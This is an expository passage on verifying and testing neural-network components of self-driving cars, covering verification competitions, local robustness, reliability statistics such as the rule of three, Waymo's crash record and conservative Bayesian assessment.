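Verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex. Their developers compete every year on shared problems, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. The limit was 116 seconds per problem, and many took about two seconds. The main track also grew to 24 sets of problems, from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

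The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with systematic splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems. Its results on ACAS Xu and four sets of image problems were:

| Networks | Problems | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small object detector (YOLO) | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
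| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The proportions are weak evidence of how robust networks are in general, because the people who set the problems chose difficult ones. For the vision transformers (a newer type of image network), they left out images that a simple method could already verify and images for which an attack had found a violation.

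The table does show that size alone no longer rules out a proof. VGG16 has 138 million weights, about 18 times as many as SMIRK's pedestrian detector. The YOLO network most resembles such a detector, although its images are only 52 pixels wide and its designers simplified it to make verification easier. The traffic sign networks are much smaller than VGG16, and two of the three classified more than 95 per cent of their German test images correctly. Yet α,β-CROWN could not prove any of the properties it checked for these three networks, and it found violations of most of those properties.

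### Trust in the verifier

Verifiers have bugs, which can make their proofs wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or unsupported, including the winner, which gave one. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. Those proofs may be correct, since no other tool found a violation, but the winner's developers, who proposed this set of problems, warn that it may not expose false proofs.

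Verifiers usually reason about exact numbers, but a computer in a car rounds after every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of these operations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. A manufacturer is unlikely to train such a network by accident, but the experiment shows that a proof about the mathematical function may not hold for the program that runs in the car. This is a case of Fetzer's objection that engineers can address.

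One remedy is to verify the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of neural network code with known verdicts, which developers can use to test tools for verifying such code. Another remedy is to have the verifier produce a proof that a separate checker can confirm. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for the verifier Marabou. Doing everything inside a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, is harder. Daggitt (2026) warns that merely writing down the network in a proof assistant can crash it, because even small networks have tens of millions of weights.

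### Local robustness

The ACAS Xu properties could name the dangerous situations. For images, nobody can write down the set that shows a pedestrian, so researchers usually prove something else. They take one image, allow every pixel value to change by up to some small amount δ, and ask whether the network's answer can change. If it cannot, the network is *locally robust* at that image:

for every *x′* with |*x′* − *x*| ≤ δ in every pixel, *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*)

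The two-pixel network had a problem of this form, with mid-grey as the image and δ = 0.1. The definition doesn't need the missing specification because it only compares the network's answer with the network's answer to the original image, so it doesn't require either answer to be right.

A more useful measure, *certified accuracy*, also takes the correct label into account. It is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the answer is stable. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained specifically to make such proofs possible. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, one network classified 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66.0 per cent for changes of up to 2 shades out of 255. Another network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 shades, or about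 3 per cent of the brightness range, classified 57.2 per cent of the unaltered photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5 per cent. Protection against the larger changes thus greatly reduced ordinary accuracy.

No useful detector can be robust at every possible image if robustness means giving exactly the same answer after any small change. Take an image of an empty road and one of the same road with a pedestrian, and blend the first into the second in steps of at most 2 shades per pixel, which takes no more than 128 steps. If no step changes the detector's answer, it gives the same answer for both images, which is wrong for one of them. A working detector therefore has to change its answer at some step, and it is not robust there. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call robustness at every image global resilience, but their definition allows outputs that are similar rather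 than equal.

The weaker version, which requires that a small change to the input shift the network's scores only slightly, avoids this problem. But Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks, and it still doesn't specify which images show pedestrians.

### From sampled images to the road

Suppose engineers collect *N* images of roads, check the labels, and prove that the detector is correct and locally robust at every one. Their proof covers *N* neighbourhoods, each containing a vast number of images, rather than just *N* images. To conclude that the detector works on the road, they must also assume that every image the camera will record lies in one of these neighbourhoods.

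That premise is false because even the next image from the same drive lies outside the neighbourhood of the previous one. The car travels at 15 metres per second and takes ten images per second, so it moves 1.5 metres between images. The edge of a lane marking then falls on different pixels, and some of them change from dark grey to nearly white, which is far more than the 2 shades the neighbourhood allows.

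The proofs cover only inputs inside the *N* neighbourhoods. The earlier argument about *f* and *g* still applies, because another network *g* could agree with *f* throughout all *N* neighbourhoods and miss a pedestrian elsewhere. The step from the sampled images to those the network meets on the road is inductive, as it was for ordinary tests.

A proof of local robustness adds some evidence to a passed test, because it rules out that the network would have failed on a slightly noisier copy of the same image. But statistically, *N* neighbourhoods around *N* sampled images are still only *N* observations. The certified accuracy of 66 per cent is an estimate from 10,000 test images, and it applies to new photographs only if they resemble the test images. Even if the verifier were fast enough to run on each new image in the car, it would not close this gap, because it would prove only that the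 detector's answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong.

One could also choose neighbourhoods that matter more for driving. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson point out in *Verification of the learned model* that robustness to weather is more meaningful for a self-driving car than robustness to changes in contrast. Weather is difficult to describe as a set of pixel changes. Camera movement is easier, and the 2026 competition included a set of problems about it, in which networks recognise indoor objects for a robot whose camera may shift or turn slightly. The winning tool proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the shifts are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, which the braking car covers in less than a millionth of a second.

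### Learning the input condition

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, tried to learn the missing condition on images from labelled examples. They studied an Audi network that takes a camera image and outputs the next point for the car to steer towards. They wanted to prove that the network never steers the car far to the left when the road bends sharply to the right. The condition on the output is easy to write as an inequality. For the condition on the input, they had people label images by whether the road bends right, then trained a second, small network to tell the two kinds apart.

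The second network takes as input the values of a few units near the end of the Audi network, rather than the image. These units also determine the steering. The verifier can therefore search over their values instead of millions of pixels, checking whether any combination makes the second network report a right-hand bend while the Audi network steers far left. An unrestricted search may find combinations that no road would ever produce, so Cheng and colleagues recorded the range of each unit on the training images, and often the differences between neighbouring units, and searched only within those limits.

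The researchers proved the property about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never steers straight ahead in a right-hand bend, and suspected that the network itself was at fault. The second network did little better than chance at detecting some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, probably because the Audi network discards information it doesn't need for steering before its last layers.

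The guarantee rests on two assumptions. One is that the unit values stay within the recorded limits on the road. The car can check this for every image and raise a warning if a value falls outside them, but the limits were recorded on one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany. The other is that the second network, having classified all its training images correctly, will also recognise every right-hand bend it meets. Cheng and colleagues call this "perfect generalization", and it is the same kind of assumption that the proof was meant to replace.

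They also allow for errors by the second network. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the second network misses it. The proof doesn't cover such images, so the claim holds only with probability 1 − γ. This guarantee can look stronger than it is when right-hand bends are rare. If 5 per cent of images show them and the second network misses one in a hundred of those, γ is only 0.0005, but the proof leaves out 1 per cent of the bends. Engineers also have to estimate γ from labelled samples, so the guarantee depends on test results.

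For the pedestrian detector, the method would be circular. The input condition would be "there is a pedestrian ahead", and a network that learned this condition would itself be a pedestrian detector. The proof would show that the two detectors agree. Because the second detector takes its input from the first one's late layers, both would miss a pedestrian if the first one's early layers discarded the information needed to detect them.

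Another set of competition problems uses a network to generate the images. The generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings and produces a small picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The properties can therefore refer to distance, as in ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and found violations of 12. But the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, and engineers can only find out whether real roads look like those pictures by comparing samples.

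### Proofs written by AI

Proving programs correct used to take so much skilled work that few projects attempted it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that even small proofs took a lot of human effort. AI is now taking over much of this work. In *P³* (2026), a language model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The proof assistant Lean checks the proof and rejects it if it is faulty, so nobody has to trust the model. An accepted proof covers even inputs that nobody tested. *P³* also introduces a set of tasks from real open-source software, because earlier task sets came mostly from textbooks and programming contests.

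AI can also write the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University spent about two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to build vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner. The organisers marked none of its answers as wrong, which is a good test record but doesn't prove that vibecheck is correct.

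These advances make proofs easier to produce, but a proof still requires a statement to prove. *AlgoVeri* (2026) divides a verified program into an implementation, a specification and a proof. The checker confirms that the implementation meets the specification, but not that the specification is what people wanted. For example, if an engineer forgot the clause that forbids the braking program from braking when no pedestrian is reported, an AI could write a program that brakes all the time, with a valid proof that it meets the specification. The car would be useless, and dangerous to anyone driving behind it.

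*AuXSpec* (2026) argues that specification becomes a more important barrier as models get better at writing code and proofs. It uses AI to write the specifications too, starting from programming problems in ordinary language. For a programming exercise, people can often check whether the specification faithfully captures the problem by comparing it with the original description and trying a few examples.

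A pedestrian detector is a much harder case. An AI might well produce a formal condition on pixels that separates images with pedestrians from images without them, since any neural network with a yes-or-no output is already such a condition. Engineers could adopt a very large and accurate network as the specification, then try to prove that the car's smaller network always agrees with it. If they succeeded, they would still have to show the large network pictures of people in wheelchairs or bear costumes to find out whether it recognises them.

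## How much failure-free operation shows

A proof about the pedestrian detector would need a specification that nobody can write, so engineers have to test the braking car and count its failures. At best, they will see no failures in a long series of trials. A short calculation shows that this evidence is adequate for many ordinary machines but far too weak for the most critical ones.

### Three divided by *p*

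Suppose the engineers stage emergencies on a test track with a mannequin, and the car passes a trial if it stops in time. Assume that it fails each trial with the same probability *p*, and that no trial affects the others. The probability that it passes *n* trials in a row is then

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 1 per cent, the car has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 trials in a row, so 100 straight passes are only weak evidence that *p* is lower. Its chance of passing 299 in a row is just under 5 per cent. After 299 straight passes, engineers can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1 per cent of such emergencies.

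Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives a general rule. For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. It takes about 3,000 passes to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to show one below 1 in a million. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one trial fails, the engineers can still reach 95 per cent confidence with 4.7/*p* trials, and if two fail, with 6.3/*p*, provided they don't change the car. If they repair the fault, they have a different car, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

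Ghost braking needs a separate test because it happens when there is no emergency. This test measures hours of ordinary driving instead of counting trials. If the car brakes for nothing at a constant rate of λ times per hour, the chance that it never does so in *t* hours is e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>, and the engineers need about 3/λ hours without a false stop. If they tolerate one false stop in a million hours, they have to drive for 3 million hours without one, which is 162 million kilometres at 54 km/h.

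### What 95 per cent confidence means

The 95 per cent describes the test. A car with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would fail at least one of the 299 trials with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This doesn't mean that a car that passes has a 95 per cent chance of having a lower failure rate. If 1,000 manufacturers each built a car that fails in exactly 1 per cent of emergencies, about 50 of the cars would pass all 299 trials by luck. Each of those 50 manufacturers could then announce, with 95 per cent confidence, that its car fails in less than 1 per cent of emergencies, and all 50 would be wrong. The credibility of such an announcement depends on how many cars had failure rates of 1 per cent or more to begin with, which the trials don't measure.

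A bound on the failure rate also does not show which emergencies the car fails in. Suppose that one emergency in 2,000 involves a wheelchair user, and that the car never brakes for wheelchair users but handles every other emergency correctly. It has a 22 per cent chance of passing 3,000 trials, after which the engineers will state that it fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies. Their statement will be true even though the car fails whenever the emergency involves a wheelchair user. More trials would make this outcome less likely, but the bound after *n* passes is 3/*n*, which never reaches zero.

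All of this assumes that the staged emergencies are a fair sample of real ones. Whether they are is a separate and often more serious problem.

### One failure in a billion hours

The requirement that engineers quote most often for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion (10<sup>9</sup>) hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this number as reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about one chance in ten of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also mention a processor for urban trains that had to fail less than once in 10<sup>12</sup> hours. By the rule above, showing that a system meets the airliner requirement takes 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or 342,000 years.

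*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year by two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, starts from a slightly different requirement, a 10<sup>−9</sup> chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A system that only just meets it fails once in about 10<sup>10</sup> hours on average, which is more than a million years. Testing several copies side by side divides the time by the number of copies, so 10 copies need 114,000 years and 10,000 copies need 114. Such systems are expensive, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

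Those figures are the average times to first failure for a system that just meets the requirement. Butler and Finelli chose them because stopping at the first failure gives the shortest possible test of this kind, and they warn that such a short test carries a large risk of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one. A failure-free test at 95 per cent confidence takes three times as long, or about 342 years with 10,000 copies.

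Butler and Finelli were writing about ordinary programs, but the same arithmetic applies to learned components.

### Why debugging does not shorten the test

Engineers usually test a program until it fails, repair the fault and test again, and the intervals between failures get longer. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to these intervals and predicts the failure rate of the latest version, so it seems to let engineers claim high reliability without testing long enough to demonstrate it.

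Butler and Finelli applied one such model to six programs from an earlier experiment. The first program failed on 98 per cent of its inputs after one repair and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after six. On average, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in a ten-hour flight, so it may fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10<sup>15</sup>. If the trend held, 23 repairs would achieve that rate. But engineers can repair a bug only after it has caused a failure, and the 23rd bug would cause one in about 10<sup>14</sup> inputs. At ten inputs a second, they would wait some 340,000 years for that failure. For the other five programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. This calculation favours the model because it assumes that a trend from six data points continues for eleven more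 orders of magnitude.

Littlewood and Strigini saw the same thing in test data from a command and control system:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the first row and the last, the testers spent nearly twelve times as long on the system and made it less than four times as reliable. Total test time was 22 times the mean time to failure in the first row and about 70 times in the last. This is only one system, but Littlewood and Strigini report that they had seen the pattern consistently. Their plausible explanation is that bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so engineers remove them first. The remaining bugs are harder to find, and removing one improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each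 caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Most growth models also assume that repairs work. But a repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident that it hasn't except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure, which is the same test the original program faced.

This problem is more serious with a neural network. A programmer who corrects one line can often show that the change affects only a few cases. If the pedestrian detector misses wheelchair users, engineers retrain it with more images of them, which can change all of its millions of weights. The new network may detect wheelchair users but miss cyclists whom the old one detected. Engineers can rerun the old tests to look for such losses, but they have less reason than the programmer to assume that the old record still applies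 to inputs they did not test.

### Systems that can be tested quickly

Butler and Finelli do identify one kind of system for which enough testing is feasible. The expected test time is the time needed to test one input, multiplied by the number of inputs in a mission and divided by the allowed probability of failure in that mission. A system that receives few inputs in real use, but can process each one quickly in a test, therefore needs much less time. With a tenth of a second per test and a permitted failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> in ten hours, the expected times are:

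| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 16 months |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They regard the lower rows as optimistic because systems with few inputs usually take longer to process each one, and somebody also has to check whether each answer was right. Designers cannot choose the input rate freely, since a flight control system needs at least ten inputs per second to fly the aircraft.

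An emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor is a better candidate, because it has to act only when something else has gone wrong, which is rare. British nuclear guidelines of the time barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Supporting a claim at that limit takes about 30,000 failure-free demands, which a test rig can simulate. Requirements have since become stricter. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back after 20 years, notes that the protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail less than once in a billion demands, a hundredth of the rate allowed at Sizewell B.

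They also point out that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The main concerns are then whether the simulator works properly and whether the program that marks the results can recognise a wrong one, rather than how many trials were run. Engineers may be able to settle both questions for a program that calculates something, but for a pedestrian detector they also have to show that the simulated streets look enough like real ones.

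Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, although other writers have credited them with figures such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for tests.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

The rule of three does not give the probability that the car will get through next year without a failure, which is what most people want to know. To calculate that, an assessor has to state what failure rates seemed plausible before the test, and then update those beliefs with the results. Littlewood and Strigini worked this out in 1993 for an assessor who starts with no useful opinion and treats every constant failure rate λ, from zero upwards, as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the assessor's belief about λ follows the curve *t*e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>, which favours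 low rates. Averaging the chance of surviving another *s* hours over that curve gives

P(no failure in the next *s* hours) = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

If *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one, a one in ten chance of running for another 9,000, and about a one in 1,000 chance of running for another million. An assessor would have to observe a billion failure-free hours to conclude that the system has an even chance of completing another billion.

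The result requires a constant failure rate, so the system must not change and its operating conditions must not become more demanding. The test must also resemble real use, an issue that Littlewood and Strigini deliberately set aside. Their calculation starts from the assumption that a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures per hour is as plausible as one between 0 and 1, which they themselves call "rather unrealistic". They had first tried another way of expressing ignorance, but it gives no usable prediction when there have been no failures, which is the case that matters here.

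A different starting assumption would change the answer, but not by enough to help. If the assessor weights each failure rate λ by 1/√λ, a common choice that favours low rates, the system has an even chance of running another 3*t* hours without failure, instead of another *t*. After 1,000 failure-free hours, that is 3,000 hours, still far from a billion. An assessor who starts with good reasons to trust the system can conclude much more, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons.

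The calculation also shows that, for an assessor who initially regards all failure rates as equally plausible, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent probability that λ is below 3/*t*. The usual misreading of "95 per cent confidence" as a 95 per cent probability is therefore correct for someone who holds this rather strange belief.

### 275 million miles

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the rule of three to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. This would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, twelve and a half years.

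Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in a growing number of US cities, has now driven almost exactly that distance. In September 2026, it reported that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June.

Two fatal crashes fall within those miles. In San Francisco in January 2025, an empty Waymo was stopped at a red light with another car stopped behind it when the collision occurred. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* states that Waymo was not at fault. In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a car park, and the collision threw the rider into the path of another car. A third death, in Dallas in August 2026, came after the period had ended. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that, according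 to police, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

In *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, Reyes (2026), a Texas injury lawyer, finds that the records of these three crashes do not establish that a Waymo caused a death. Reyes also notes that no final decision on fault supports the early accounts, some of which come from Waymo's own reports. In Tempe, police linked the second car's driver to a hit-and-run charge, but that does not explain why the motorcycle hit the Waymo.

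Leaving out both crashes would make the comparison unfair, because the figure of 1.09 includes every death on the road, whoever was to blame. Even if the 271 million miles were counted as free of deaths, they would fall just short of 275 million. If both crashes count, the best estimate of Waymo's rate is 0.74 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, but the 95 per cent upper bound is 2.3, about twice the national figure. With two fatal crashes on its record, the fleet would need about 578 million miles to bring the bound down to 1.09.

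The comparison is rough in other ways. The national rate includes motorways, which Waymo's figures leave out. It also counts each death once, whereas Waymo's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and does not publish a separate rate for them.

### Injuries and other crashes

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same miles provide much stronger evidence about injury rates. Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes in which somebody reported an injury. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,020. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with an expected total of about 58. Seven of Waymo's crashes injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93. Chance cannot plausibly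 explain differences this large.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it publishes the data behind them, and an independent study reaches similar conclusions. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64, or 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent below the rate of about 4 per million for human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82 per cent.

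The two sets of results differ more from city to city:

| Area | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | IIHS: difference in police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | not covered |
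| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

The last column covers an earlier period and includes crashes without injuries, so it need not match the one before it. IIHS had little data for Austin. The difference in San Francisco is harder to dismiss, and shows how much the measured benefit depends on which crashes are counted and what they are compared with. Waymo adjusts the human benchmark to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the number of human injury crashes to allow for the 32 per cent it assumes go unreported. Both adjustments are sensible but inexact. IIHS had to judge from written reports which of 736 crashes, across all companies, were serious enough to include, and kept 22 per cent.

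The causes of the crashes also favour Waymo. In *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026), a journalist reviewed the company's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Fault was mixed or unclear in four. In one of those four, which is close to the running example of this subject, a Waymo in Santa Monica braked from 17 miles per hour and hit a child near a school at 6. Waymo maintains that a human driver could not have stopped faster, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly while parents were dropping off their children. These accounts rely on Waymo's own descriptions, and the company does not publish findings of fault.

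IIHS's president concludes that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and the evidence supports that. People choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi also have no proof that the taxi driver is safe.

### Adding up miles from different systems

The rule of three assumes that every trial tests the same system. Waymo pools miles from several years of software releases because smaller subsets would give less precise results. It notes that researchers studying automatic emergency braking also pool data, sometimes across manufacturers. Pooling is a reasonable way to find out whether a technology has reduced crashes, but it is less suitable for judging the current release, which accounts for only some of those miles.

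Those miles may be few. Waymo (2026) had reported a total of 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the following three months. If it had used one unchanged release throughout and had no fatal crash, the upper bound on that release's rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, five and a half times the national figure. At the same pace, Waymo would need about sixteen months to collect 275 million miles with one release, and repairing any fault during that time would restart the count.

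There is a good argument for counting at least part of the record from earlier releases toward a new one, since each release is mostly a revision of the one before and the developers are trying to improve it. If every release were at least as safe as the last, the combined record would understate how safe the newest one is. But that assumption is a claim about the development process, and miles driven with old releases cannot establish it for a new one.

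Littlewood and Strigini studied a similar question about companies' development methods. If a method has produced *n* systems and all were reliable enough, an assessor who started with no opinion about the method should expect the next system to be reliable enough with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, there is still one chance in twelve that the next system will not be reliable enough. Successive releases of one system resemble each other more than separate projects do, so the true figure for Waymo may well be better. It is unclear how much better, because software engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, as Littlewood and Strigini observe. The number of changed weights would be a poor measure for neural networks, since a small change in many weights may do nothing and a small change in a few may matter a great deal.

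Waymo's operating areas and cars also change. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program is reliable *in a particular environment*, and that testers had no method for predicting its reliability in a different one. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to drive without a human in Las Vegas, San Diego, Tampa and Denver. Denver gets a lot of snow, unlike the five areas in Waymo's figures. The company was also starting to test its newest system in a different car, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. A new car can have its sensors in different positions and need a different distance to stop, so results from the old cars apply to it only in part.

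### A safer average and a correct release

Waymo's mileage is strong evidence that its cars, averaged over releases, cities and years, have had fewer crashes than human drivers. It is only weak evidence that the release now on the road behaves correctly, because a fleet can have an excellent average while every car in it makes the same mistake in some uncommon situation.

Passing a stopped school bus is such a mistake. American drivers must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars drove past stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company recalled its software in December 2025 to correct this. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said all its cars had the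 new software. If the reports are accurate, the correction did not remove the fault, but they don't show that it made things worse, because the cars also drove many more miles after that date than before it.

Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these incidents have no effect on its injury figures. Crash statistics can also leave out actual crashes. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a motorway near San Francisco that it was not supposed to use, and it stopped in a traffic lane. As Understanding AI describes, a car swerving round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.5 metres) onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes this crash because nothing touched the Waymo. It counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because police data on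 human drivers have the same limit.

Waymo decides whether each release is "safe enough" before that release has driven any miles in public, so it has to rely on evidence other than its crash record. It does not claim that the crash record shows its cars to be safe enough.

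## How far prior evidence can shorten the test

Before a car drives its first public mile, its developers already have a good deal of evidence about it from design reviews, simulation and the record of their earlier systems. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) also counts the development team's expertise and successful operation in other environments as evidence. The calculations of failure-free operation leave out this evidence, so one can fairly object that they make the task look harder than it is. In slides on driverless cars, Strigini (2021) agrees that an assessor has to consider all the evidence available before the driving starts, but adds "and even then, it may be very hard".

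An assessor can put such evidence into the *prior*, the beliefs about the failure rate that Bayes' theorem updates with the test results. But the theorem needs a complete prior, with a probability for every range of possible failure rates. An assessor may have good grounds for being 90 per cent sure that a component fails less than once in a million uses, but no grounds for any view on how often it fails otherwise. Statisticians usually fill this gap with a mathematically convenient curve, which can determine the result if the tests produce no failures, though the data soon outweigh it if they produce many.

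In *conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI), the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than a full prior distribution. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the component after the tests.

### A component that may be perfect

In the simplest case, the assessor states only a prior probability θ that the component never fails. The component then passes *n* independent tests, and the assessor wants to know how confident to be that its failure rate is at most *p*.

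The answer depends on where the remaining probability, 1 − θ, lies. If it lay at or below *p*, it would support the claim. If it lay far above *p*, the component would probably have failed a test by now, so the passes would almost rule it out. The least favourable place is just above *p*, where the claim is false but a long run of passes is as likely as it can be. A component with that failure rate passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and a perfect one passes them with certainty. By Bayes' theorem, the assessor's confidence is therefore at least

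θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

With θ = 0.9 and *p* = 10<sup>−6</sup>, confidence starts at 90 per cent and reaches 95 per cent after about 750,000 passes, instead of the 3 million that the rule of three requires. An assessor who puts the probability of perfection at 50 per cent needs 2.9 million passes, almost as many as without the prior evidence, while one who starts at 95 per cent needs no tests.

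Airliner software may be a real example. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) observe in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that the aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical level that has any. They add that meeting these objectives mostly involves examining documents and code rather than measuring failure rates. They suggest that the purpose of this work is to raise the probability that the software has no serious fault. If that probability is 99 per cent, the software has at least a 99 per cent chance of completing every flight the aircraft type ever makes without a serious failure, even over a billion flights. This is a theory about what certifiers implicitly believe, and Rushby and colleagues proposed experiments to test whether the numbers support it and whether certifiers find it plausible.

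This argument does not work for perception components. A perfect component never fails, so a single failure reduces θ to zero, and the formula then gives no confidence. Pedestrian detectors are known to fail, and SMIRK's requirements allow for failures. The belief that a component is perfect also comes largely from checking it against its specification, and nobody can write one for a detector.

### The version for road vehicles

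Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, replaced perfection with a very demanding target set by the developers, a rate of at most ε fatal events per mile. Their assessor believes with probability θ that the car meets this target. The assessor is also certain that the rate is at least some tiny number *p<sub>l</sub>*, because a tyre can burst on a motorway however good the software is. The model assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that what happens in one mile does not affect another.

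Their theorem states that the least favourable prior puts all its probability on just two failure rates, one that meets the goal and one that violates the claim. If there have been no deaths in *n* miles, these are ε and a rate just above *p*, and confidence that the true rate is at most *p* is at least

θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> / (θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

for any *p* above ε. Zhao and colleagues set *p* to the American death rate that RAND used, and ε to a hundredth of it, or about one death in 9 billion miles. For 95 per cent confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, the formula requires:

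| Prior probability that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

RAND's figure, which uses no prior, was 275 million miles. A sceptical assessor needs more miles than that, and a confident one needs far fewer. But for 69 million miles to be enough, the assessor must be 90 per cent sure, before the car has driven on public roads, that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simpler safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car safely without using machine learning, but they do not expect it to come from the learned components.

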